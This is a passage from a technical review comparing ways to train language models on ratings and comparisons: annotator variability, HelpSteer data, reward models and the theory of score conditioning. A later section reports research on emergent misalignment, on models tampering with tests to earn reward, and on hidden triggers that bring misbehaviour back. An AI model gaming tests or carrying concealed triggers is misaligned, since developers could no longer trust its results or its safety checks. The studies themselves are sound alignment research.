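NCA needs the same gaps and an estimate of the normalising constant Z(x). Its target for a response's implicit reward, ln(K·w_i), equals r_i/α − ln Ẑ(x), where Ẑ(x) is the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K scored responses. A constant added to every score shifts both terms equally, so it cancels here too. It would not cancel if a developer estimated Z(x) from a different annotator's scores.

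### A lenient rater and an extreme one

Two imaginary raters, one lenient and one extreme, illustrate these requirements. In the running example, a careful rater gives A, B, C and D scores of 9, 8, 3 and 1. The lenient rater adds 2 to every score, giving 11, 10, 5 and 3, or 10, 10, 5 and 3 if the scale stops at 10. The extreme rater uses only the ends of the scale, giving 10, 10, 1 and 1. The table uses α = 1.

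| Method | Lenient rater, no upper limit | Lenient rater, limit of 10 | Extreme rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning | Every label is 2 too high | A and B share a label; C and D are 2 too high | A and B share a label, and so do C and D |
| DPO, pairs made from scores | No change | Loses the pair A over B | Loses A over B and C over D |
| InfoNCA | No change | Target gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0 | The same, and the gap between B and C grows from 5 to 9 |
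| NCA | No change | Targets for A and B become 0.69 each, instead of 1.07 and 0.07 | The same, and C's target falls from −4.93 to −8.31 |

A lenient rater harms a conditioned model mainly when the dataset also contains other raters' scores. If the lenient rater scored the whole dataset, the developer could simply request a higher score. Suppose instead that the careful rater and the lenient one each score half the data, the scale stops at 10, and responses of every quality are equally common. The label 10 then appears on every response that deserves a 10 and on half of those that deserve an 8 or a 9. As a result, half of the responses the model writes when asked for a 10 deserve less. If the extreme rater replaces the lenient one and gives a 10 to everything that deserves at least a 6, the share rises to two thirds.

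DPO is the least affected by differences in how raters use the scale. The extreme rater's ties even help, because they keep B from becoming the rejected response in a pair with A. InfoNCA and NCA are unaffected by a rater's leniency, but they are affected by how widely a rater spreads scores. Doubling every gap between scores has the same effect as halving α, so these methods favor the top-scored responses more strongly on the prompts that an extreme rater happened to score.

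The protection against leniency also requires the same person to score every response to a prompt. If the careful rater scores A and the lenient one scores B, B gets a 10 and A a 9, and all four methods learn the wrong order. *HelpSteer2* reports that having each annotator rate both responses to a prompt in sequence produced better calibrated scores.

Real raters do vary this much. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert saw only one of three categories of painting, so the paintings may explain some of the spread.

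### The same responses, rated and compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the best evidence for language models on whether ratings and comparisons carry different information, since Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses. Three to five annotators per prompt rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and the four other HelpSteer attributes. They then chose the better response, graded how much better it was and explained why. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences.

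Preference strength correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the scores differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred one, the scores differed by one point in 58.0% of cases. Gaps between ratings therefore seem to reflect how much better one response is, as InfoNCA and NCA require. But the annotators compared the responses just after rating them, so the correlation may partly reflect their desire to be consistent.

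Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can distinguish responses more finely than a five-point scale. But some of these preferences must be accidental. If three annotators who see no difference each pick a "slightly better" response at random, all three pick the same one a quarter of the time. Otherwise, their average preference is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Under the guidelines, annotators also had to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so some of the remaining preferences may be based on length alone.

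### Agreement before and after filtering

Both projects measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Stage | Helpfulness ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| With clearer guidelines, extra reviews and only the three closest annotations | 0.706 | – |
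| After removing items on which those three differed by more than 2 | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After removing pairs with an average preference of zero | – | 0.878 |

For the preferences, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations of each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs on which those three were more than two steps apart. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three were −1, 2 and 3, which span four steps, so they dropped the pair. Finally, they set aside the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The vendor and the researchers also filtered the ratings heavily, together excluding about half of all annotations.

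Wang and colleagues compare the final kappa of 0.878 for preferences with 0.791 for helpfulness. The fairer figure for preferences is 0.843, from before tied pairs were removed, because the ratings had no such filter. Any procedure that keeps the most similar annotations will raise kappa, however careful the annotators were. Before filtering, the two figures were close, although the 0.465 for ratings comes from an early stage when the rating guidelines were still unclear. These annotators did not agree much more on comparisons than on ratings. The last filter also removes many of the close pairs on which comparisons were supposed to be more informative.

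Low agreement on some of the other attributes is a problem for SteerLM. Even after filtering, kappa was only 0.428 for coherence, 0.427 for complexity and 0.548 for verbosity. A request for a verbosity of 2 is therefore much vaguer than a request for a helpfulness of 4. SteerLM's relabelling evens out differences between individual annotators, but it cannot give an attribute a consistent meaning if the annotators did not share one. Agreement on correctness was much higher, at 0.793, but its correlation with helpfulness was 0.94, so the two tags provide nearly the same information.

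### Reward models trained on each format

Rating quality appears to matter a great deal. The HelpSteer2 team trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2, which had at least three annotators per response, scored 88.8%, while the one trained on the first HelpSteer, which had only one, scored 66.1%. Models trained on HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant scored 73.9% and 79.1%. HelpSteer2 also had newer prompts and responses, so better agreement among annotators is only part of the explanation.

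Wang and colleagues compared the two formats by training reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They trained regression models to predict the ratings and Bradley–Terry models on the comparisons. The margin and scaled Bradley–Terry losses use the strength of each preference in the same way as margin DPO and scaled DPO.

| Training | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
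| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, but with pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

Regression on helpfulness and scaled Bradley–Terry scored only 0.3 points apart. Sampling error on the 2,985 test items is about a point either way, but smaller for the difference between two models tested on the same items. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the annotation format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores the strength of the preferences, scored 1.2 points below the scaled version. But the margin loss also uses preference strength and gained nothing, so how a loss uses it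 matters.

The combined model's RewardBench score of 93.7 is the best evidence that comparisons add something to ratings. When Wang and colleagues made the pairs from the ratings instead, the second round of training did not improve the model. The gain from real comparisons is small, though, and the combined model scored 93.3 when trained without 42 prompts that overlapped slightly with RewardBench. They also picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes differences of a few tenths of a point even less reliable.

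Filtering had a larger effect than the choice between ratings and comparisons. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotation instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. The annotators' written explanations were less useful. A model trained to write an explanation before choosing a response scored 88.1, while one trained to output only the choice scored 90.0.

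These results cannot show whether scores are good enough for conditioning. Every RewardBench item compares two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can do well even if its score of 4 reflects different levels of quality on different prompts. The experiment also tests only reward models, not the policies that Wang and colleagues trained from the same data. A conditioned policy may handle noisy scores better or worse than a regression model.

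The two kinds of reward model differ in what their outputs mean. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, and each value has a definition. The best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to have been chosen or rejected. The HelpSteer2 team explains that Bradley–Terry training allows a different offset for every prompt, so a reward of 4 on one prompt may go to a worse response than a reward of 2 on another. Developers can use such rewards to choose the best of several responses to the same prompt, but the rewards are unsuitable as SteerLM tags or for filtering a dataset with a single cut-off.

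Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stopped using RewardBench in *HelpSteer3-Preference* because top models scored above 95% and some items give away the answer. In the mathematics items, for instance, the final answer has a different format in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. GPT-4 also labelled some of the chat items, and on those the best model from HelpSteer2-Preference trailed a rival trained partly on GPT-4's judgements by 11 to 19 points. On items that people had labelled, it was within about two points of the rival.

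### Ratings and comparisons collected separately

HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't show how well ratings and comparisons agree when annotators compare responses without having rated them immediately beforehand. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons independently, and allowed ties, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. The order implied by the ratings matched the comparison in 40.6% of 500 cases judged by humans and 42% of 42,000 cases judged by GPT-3.5.

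Most of the mismatches that Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem are mild. In the human data, the ratings and the comparison favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of cases. In another 45.0%, one was a tie and the other favoured a response. The two matched in the remaining 40.6%, which is weak agreement, since unrelated judgements with the same shares of ties and wins would match about 33% of the time.

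A more useful baseline is how often people agree with each other. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1%, so ratings match comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons match other people's. Most of the inconsistency may be ordinary noise on responses of similar quality, and Bansal and colleagues found that mismatched pairs were closer in quality than matched ones.

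The feedback format may still affect evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared the picks with another model's responses, the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare responses, while MT-Bench scores them one at a time, so methods trained on comparisons may have a slight advantage on the first two.

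Survey researchers compared ratings with rankings long before language models. In their review of that work, Wang and colleagues report that Alwin and Krosnick (1985) found the two methods captured people's overall preferences about equally well, though each captured different aspects. McCarty and Shrum (2000) found that forced rankings separated people's preferences more clearly than ratings did and produced fewer extreme answers. These findings suggest collecting both, as HelpSteer2-Preference did.

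The most detailed evidence for favoring comparisons over ratings comes from Zhao and colleagues, who had the same experts both rate and compare the same 150 paintings. All five experts in a category agreed on 42.4% of comparisons, but on only 28.7% when the researchers derived comparisons of the same pairs from the ratings. However, the comparisons gave no fixed scale. Two standard methods of converting them into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.28 points, and by 0.16 once the researchers tied the scale to a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning depends on such a scale, though DPO can do without one.

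Comparisons also took much longer. On average, an expert spent about half an hour rating 50 paintings and seven hours comparing 612 pairs of them. One expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These correlations are with different rankings, but they suggest that adding raters can take less time than switching to comparisons. The time difference is much smaller with two responses per prompt, because one comparison then replaces two ratings.

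### Judge models

A model that scores every response applies one standard, which removes differences between raters but not the other difficulties. GPT-3.5 gave most of Bansal and colleagues' responses a 5 or a 6, and gave fewer than 5% the top score of 7. A model conditioned on those scores would have few top-scoring examples to learn from. Because the range was narrow, 57.4% of the pairs also tied on GPT-3.5's ratings, compared with 40.8% on people's ratings.

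*TrustJudge* (2025) defines two kinds of inconsistency in a judge model's verdicts. The model may score A above B but choose B in a direct comparison, or it may choose A over B and B over C but not A over C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how far a judge's verdicts change when the two responses swap places, and how many verdicts would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Circular verdicts don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, because no set of hidden scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Separate scores can never form a circle, because numbers always have an order, but the judgments behind them may be just as uncertain.

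Ratings and comparisons each have advantages. According to research reviewed in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judge models agree more closely with people when comparing two responses than when scoring one. But the order of the responses affects comparisons, and length and tone sway comparisons more than scores. Scoring is also cheaper, but it makes the judge easier to fool with text written for that purpose.

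*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge contradicts itself and disagrees with people for the same reason, which is that the two responses are close in quality. Close pairs dominate the usual measures of inconsistency but matter least for ranking responses correctly. If so, that is another reason to build DPO pairs from responses that are far apart in quality.

GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt side by side, so it may have graded each response relative to the other three. A 5 on a hard prompt could then mean only that the response was the best of the four, while a 5 on an easy prompt could mean it was much better than that. Relative scores would suit InfoNCA and NCA but not reward conditioning.

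### What HelpSteer3 collected

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected only comparisons for HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators chose among the same six strengths of preference as in HelpSteer2-Preference and justified each choice in one or two sentences. The researchers used the data to train reward models for reinforcement learning, with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss that had performed best in 2024. This use doesn't require scores comparable across prompts, which may be why they didn't ask for ratings.

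Earlier datasets contained mostly simple English prompts, but people now give language models harder work. Wang and colleagues' new dataset has 40,476 pairs, covering areas that include science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part, and those who worked on the specialist subsets needed a relevant degree, experience as a software engineer or fluency in the language. Wang and colleagues chose human specialists because they knew of no evidence that a model playing a specialist could annotate as well as a human one, and they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human experts.

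Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.890 after filtering. This seems to include pairs with an average preference of zero, so it should be compared with 0.843 for HelpSteer2-Preference, not the 0.878 that Wang and colleagues list. The best reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The same starting model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference scored 77.3% and 68.6%.

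Groups of annotators still differed when they compared responses. Two vendors supplied the annotators. Verdicts from Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, science and programming prompts, clustered around "better", while those from Translated's annotators, who judged the multilingual prompts, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If the vendors caused the difference, a loss that uses preference strength will give Scale AI's pairs too much weight, but plain DPO would be unaffected.

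The groups also seem to have rewarded different things. The reward model trained on Scale AI's three subsets picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both responses were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The accuracy of the model trained on the multilingual subset fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Training on all the data gave lower scores on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench than training on either part alone.

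Instructions to annotators had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues told annotators who judged code to consider comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on these judgements scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming items, where only correctness counts and random guessing would score 50%.

Some later preference data involve no annotators. Half of Olmo 3's preference pairs rest only on the assumption that a larger model usually writes better than a smaller one.

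## Whether requesting a high score produces a better response

Requesting a 10 from a conditioned model may not produce a response that deserves a 10. The model learns to write responses like those that received a 10 in training, including any that received it by mistake. The training data may also contain very few 10s, or none.

### Conditions for a request to succeed

Researchers in control worked out when such requests succeed. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied agents that learn from recorded attempts, each labelled with its return, the total reward it earned. Suppose an attempt has H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1. They prove that the agent's average return falls short of the requested one by at most

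ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

Here α is the share of recorded attempts from the same starting situation that earned exactly the requested return, and ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result. The agent must also subtract each reward from its target as it goes, as Decision Transformer does.

For a single response to a prompt, H is 1, and ε is the chance that the judge gives a response a score other than the usual one for that response. With a perfectly consistent judge and unlimited data, the model achieves any score that the data contain for that prompt. The guarantee weakens quickly as the judge becomes less consistent. If a tenth of the responses have the requested score, a judge that departs from the usual score one time in twelve makes the bound as wide as the whole scale from 0 to 1, and human raters vary more than that.

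Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give examples in which requesting a high score fails, however much data there is. In one of them, translated here into ratings, the data for a prompt contain two kinds of response in equal numbers. The judge always gives the first kind a 9, and gives the second kind a 10 one time in ten and a 0 otherwise. Only the second kind has ever received a 10, so a model asked for a 10 always writes that kind, and its average score is 1.

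Asking for a 9 would solve this problem, but sometimes no target score works. Suppose the judge can only pass or fail a response, and it passes 90% of good responses and 10% of poor ones. If a tenth of the responses in the training data are good, half of those that pass are poor, so a model asked for a pass writes a poor response half the time.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the same fault with a gambling game. The agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose either of two gambles, and the records contain all three choices equally often. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A third of the attempts that earned 1 are therefore lucky gambles. An agent asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could have taken the certain 1. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the game, its best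 average was −0.02, while conservative Q-learning earned 1.

To remove the effect of luck, the ESPER algorithm conditions on the average return instead of the return each attempt happened to earn. It sorts attempts into groups chosen so that an attempt's group gives no information about its luck, then labels every attempt with its group's average. In the gambling game, a lucky gamble is then labeled −2.5, and only the certain reward is labeled 1.

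### Rare and absent scores

Requesting a rare score can work badly even when the judge is consistent. Training minimises the average loss over all the data, so if only 1% of the data has a given score, a model can learn the responses for that score badly while barely raising the average loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second theorem shows that, for a single response, the trained model's average reward can fall below that of a perfectly trained one by at most √(2L)/α, where L is the average KL divergence between the distributions the two models learn and α is the fraction of responses with the requested score. At the same L, the bound is ten times looser for a score on 1% of the responses than for a score on 10%. For a score that never occurs, α is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

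The model might still extrapolate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by training agents to move a simulated point on a plane, using records of a random walk that drifted towards one corner. When the reward rose gradually towards a goal in the centre, conditioned agents learned to reach it reasonably well, though a conventional method did better. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost none of the recorded attempts earned a positive total reward, and the conditioned agents never learned to earn one.

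Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can write a response that scores 10 by extrapolating from features it learned from 8s and 9s. This is plausible if a 10 improves on a 9 in the same way a 9 improves on an 8, by being clearer and more complete, but much less plausible if a 10 needs something that no lower-scored response has, such as a correct proof.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to oversight. It labels training data with the kind of evaluation behind the feedback, so that the model can learn how behaviour should change as evaluation becomes stronger. Its two experiments are small by design, so they offer only initial evidence that a model generalises this way.

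The theory also implies that the right target depends on the prompt. Conditioning gives the best possible policy when the judge is consistent and the target for each prompt is the highest score that the prompt allows. Developers normally request the same top score for every prompt, even though some prompts don't allow it. Sampling from the model and training on the results with their actual scores, as Quark does, can supply some of the missing examples.

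### One response or many turns

Several well-known objections to return conditioning concern tasks with many steps. One is that a conditioned agent cannot reliably combine the good parts of different attempts, an ability called stitching. If one attempt starts well and finishes badly, and another passes through the same midpoint and finishes well, a method that estimates the value of each step can join the two good halves. A conditioned agent has only each attempt's total score, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it can miss the combination even with unlimited data.

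The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially with the length of the task. In one example, where the result of every action is predictable, the agent needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded attempts at a task of H steps to learn the better first move, or ten billion for 20 steps. High totals require a long run of unlikely choices, so they almost never appear in the records.

Neither objection applies when the whole response counts as one action and receives one score, because the factor H² becomes 1 and there are no steps to stitch together. Treating each token as a separate action makes no difference in the ideal case, because adding a token is deterministic and the token probabilities multiply to p(y|x,s). Long responses can still suffer from poor coverage. For example, if a single error ruins a 50-step proof, few responses in the data will have the top score.

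All of these problems also occur in conversations that get one score at the end. The model only partly controls the user's replies. A user may volunteer a detail that the model should have asked for, and the conversation then gets a high score even though the model never asked. The same is true of the results an agent gets from search engines or from running code.

Paster and colleagues name conversation as one such task, but they tested their remedy, ESPER, only on games. On a scale where the best possible average is 1, Decision Transformer scored 0.80 at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048, while ESPER scored 0.99 and 0.81. SteerLM avoids part of the problem by tagging each of the assistant's turns separately, but a tag on one turn cannot credit the model for a question that proves useful three turns later.

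### What noisy labels do to a request

A simple calculation shows how much quality a request loses to rating noise. Let a response's rating be its true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of a response with rating s is then

s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error) = s/2.

Responses rated 2 have an average quality of 1, because on average half of that rating is luck. A conditioned model asked for a 2 therefore produces responses with an average quality of 1. To get an average quality of 2, the developer would have to request a 4, and only about one response in 430 has a rating that high.

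In this calculation, requesting a higher score still produces a better response. The judge's errors are equally large for every kind of response, so they reduce the benefit but don't reverse it. The result is worse in the example of the 9 and the occasional 10 because the judge scores only one kind of response erratically. Requesting the top score then selects for the kind of response the judge scores least consistently.

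Averaging the ratings of three independent raters cuts the error variance to one third, so an average rating of 2 implies an expected quality of 1.5. An attribute prediction model can reduce the error further because it learns from the ratings of many similar responses. If it predicts the average rating that a response would get, and the errors average out to zero, a response with a predicted rating of 2 has an expected quality of 2. The predicted ratings serve much the same purpose as ESPER's group averages. This reasoning is consistent with the gain that Dong and colleagues saw when they replaced human ratings with predicted tags.

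Predicted ratings are less extreme than individual ratings. In the example, about 8% of individual ratings are 2 or higher, but only 2.3% of responses have a true quality that high. A developer who relabels the data with predicted ratings should therefore check which scores still occur before choosing one as the target.

An attribute model removes inconsistent rating errors but not biases that all raters share. If every rater favours long answers, requesting high helpfulness will also mean requesting a longer answer. A language model can also learn to produce responses that the attribute model overrates. Relabelling cannot add good examples to data that contain none.

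### How closely models follow a request

Few experiments measure whether a model's responses earn the requested score. Zhang and colleagues came close when they varied the target score for Qwen2-7B-Instruct after reward-augmented DPO, which puts the scores in the prompt. They also gave the "score 10" instruction to a model trained with plain DPO, whose training data contained no such instruction. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

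| Model and requested score | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, no request | 20.93 | 18.22 |
| Plain DPO, no request | 21.46 | 19.35 |
| Plain DPO, 10 | 24.44 | 20.75 |
| Augmented DPO, 6 | 25.56 | 18.88 |
| Augmented DPO, 8 | 28.66 | 25.57 |
| Augmented DPO, 10 | 31.17 | 27.58 |

Quality rises with the requested score. Sampling error could explain each step, but the total difference of 5.6 points between requesting a 6 and requesting a 10 probably reflects real control. The instruction alone raised plain DPO by 3.0 points, so about three points of augmented DPO's ten-point lead could come from telling the model to aim for a 10. The model had presumably learned during earlier training that a request for a high score calls for a more careful answer.

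The requested score controls response quality only loosely, however. On the length-controlled measure, requesting a 6 gave better responses than plain DPO with no request, which suggests that much of what training changed does not depend on the target. A win rate against GPT-4 Turbo also cannot show whether a response to a request for a 6 would receive a 6. A direct test would have the original judge score responses to each target and compare those scores with the targets. The SteerLM 2.0 benchmarks did not provide this test either.

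*Steerable by Design* measures whether a model follows its tags, although the tags are topics rather than quality scores. The paper's main contribution is Mancelle-3B, a model that receives descriptions of the upcoming text through a separate channel from the start of pretraining. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Pythia-2.8B on about 361,000 conversations whose replies had a particular theme, plus 137,000 ordinary ones. The prompt in the SteerLM-style version lists up to four topics, each with a level from 0 to 10, and the other version uses a plain-language instruction that describes the theme.

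A judge model then scored responses for 100 new themes, rating theme presence, instruction following, and fluency each from 0 to 2. Without steering, Pythia scored about 0.27 on theme.

| Model and form of request | Theme | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, instruction in prompt, no themed training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style tags | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, trained on plain-language instructions | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
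| Mancelle, topics matched to a description | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Mancelle, topics derived from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

Training on tags more than doubled the theme score that prompting alone achieved, so the model learned to use them. Plain-language instructions worked much better with the same conversations, but the comparison favours them. The instructions had the same form in training and testing, whereas each new theme had to be translated into tags from a fixed vocabulary of 844 topics, and that translation was poor. Mancelle scored almost the same as the tagged Pythia when given topics chosen in the same way, and better when the researchers derived the topics from examples. The choice of tags may therefore explain more of the gap than the format does.

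Text in the prompt can also override a tag. The researchers had another model search for endings to the user's message that removed the theme while keeping the response fluent. The SteerLM-style model kept 73% of its theme score, the model with plain-language instructions 85%, and Mancelle 92%. When the attacker could optimise the input numerically instead of writing ordinary text, both Pythia versions kept only 33–42%, while Mancelle kept at least 81%. Tags are therefore an unreliable way to restrict a model's behaviour when the user is hostile.

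### Bad behaviour behind a label

A conditioned model can still write bad responses on request, but training with score labels may make it safer when nobody requests a bad response. If the training prompt already calls for a bad response, the model can fit the example by learning how to respond to that prompt, with less change to its behaviour elsewhere. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training, which the developer removes when the model is in use. SteerLM instead replaces a low score with a high one at that stage.

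In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with harmless traits by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt instead included the instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

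They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour in three datasets. The models still showed the narrow fault, which the instruction did not describe. Instructions unrelated to the behaviour did not reduce it. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remains afterwards.

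Reinforcement learning shows the same split. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models could earn a reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or tampering with the test. They tampered nearly 100% of the time with an added sentence in the training prompt, and almost never without it. Anthropic has used the technique in its own reinforcement learning, and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure of a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

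A model that behaves well without the label can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the label. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the inoculation prompt brought back broad misbehaviour, as did innocent prompts with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples with written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Standard safety tests would miss this misbehaviour because they don't include the triggering prompts.

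Leaving the bad examples unlabelled can still create hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without an inoculation prompt. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. The coding format had acted as an unplanned label, whereas a deliberate label at least gives the developer a known trigger to test and block.

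Another option is a label that users cannot type. Lu and colleagues suggested deleting the tokens for Quark's low-scoring groups, and Africa and Holmes (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They taught a frozen model the meaning of a new token using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the bad trait and one without. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt during fine-tuning and deleted it before deployment.

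On tasks such as reckless sports advice, models trained with an ordinary English inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when that prompt was typed back in. When training instead used a token that was then deleted, typing the same English description produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. Teaching the token a meaning first was important, because when Africa and Holmes skipped that step, a typed look-alike of the token could bring the trait back. This is a reason to doubt that deleting Quark's tokens would be enough.

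The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, where an ordinary English inoculation prompt generally left a weaker trigger. An attacker with access to the model's weights could also recover much of the trait in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the behaviour is still in the model, but that triggering it takes an input users cannot normally supply.

Riché and colleagues replaced the label with a small set of added weights that already produce the bad trait. They attached these weights during training and discarded them afterwards. The method left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting and also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. Its advantage was uncertain when averaged over nine setups. In the sports test by Africa and Holmes, the method also erased the trait the training was meant to teach.

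None of these inoculation experiments used a numerical score as the label. "Quality: 1" describes a fault much less precisely than "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", and irrelevant instructions failed in Tan and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that precision matters. However, a conditioned model is trained on both high and low scores, which should teach it what they mean. The closest evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues, who pretrained models with markers for good and bad text. The models produced much less toxic text after the good marker, but adversarial prompts could still elicit it.

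A developer who needs the ability gone has to remove it from the weights. Africa and Holmes tested one method that sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters before deployment. On their main tasks, this method left less of the bad trait than any label did, but on two of the three models it also kept less of what the training was meant to teach.

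## What the direct comparisons show

Fair comparisons between the families are rare. In NVIDIA's experiments with Llama 2 70B, for instance, SteerLM used ratings that the DPO baselines did not have. Four later works compare methods under more similar conditions. *HelpSteer2* compares SteerLM with DPO and PPO. Zhang and colleagues compare reward-augmented DPO with SteerLM, Directional Preference Alignment, InfoNCA and NCA. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compares text labels with SteerLM's numerical ones and with DPO. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang and colleagues) compares three forms of DPO with two online methods.

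| Work | Starting model | Source of the scores | Judge | Who trained the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2* | Llama 3 70B | People, and a reward model trained on their ratings | GPT-4 Turbo | SteerLM's developers |
| Zhang and colleagues | The 7B SFT model behind Zephyr | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Not stated |
| Abadal Lloret and colleagues, dialogue test | Pythia 2.8B after SFT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Same team for SteerLM; the DPO model is a public one |
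| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | People, and a reward model trained on their judgements | GPT-4 Turbo | Same team for every method |

### SteerLM, DPO and PPO on Llama 3 70B

HelpSteer2 first used SFT on Daring Anteater, which has 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them synthetic. DPO and PPO started from the resulting model, while SteerLM trained on the same conversations with tags added. The first round of DPO used 7,221 pairs made from the human helpfulness ratings, excluding ties. One reward model supplied SteerLM's tags, PPO's rewards and the rankings for a second round of DPO.

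| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO, one round | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, two rounds | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

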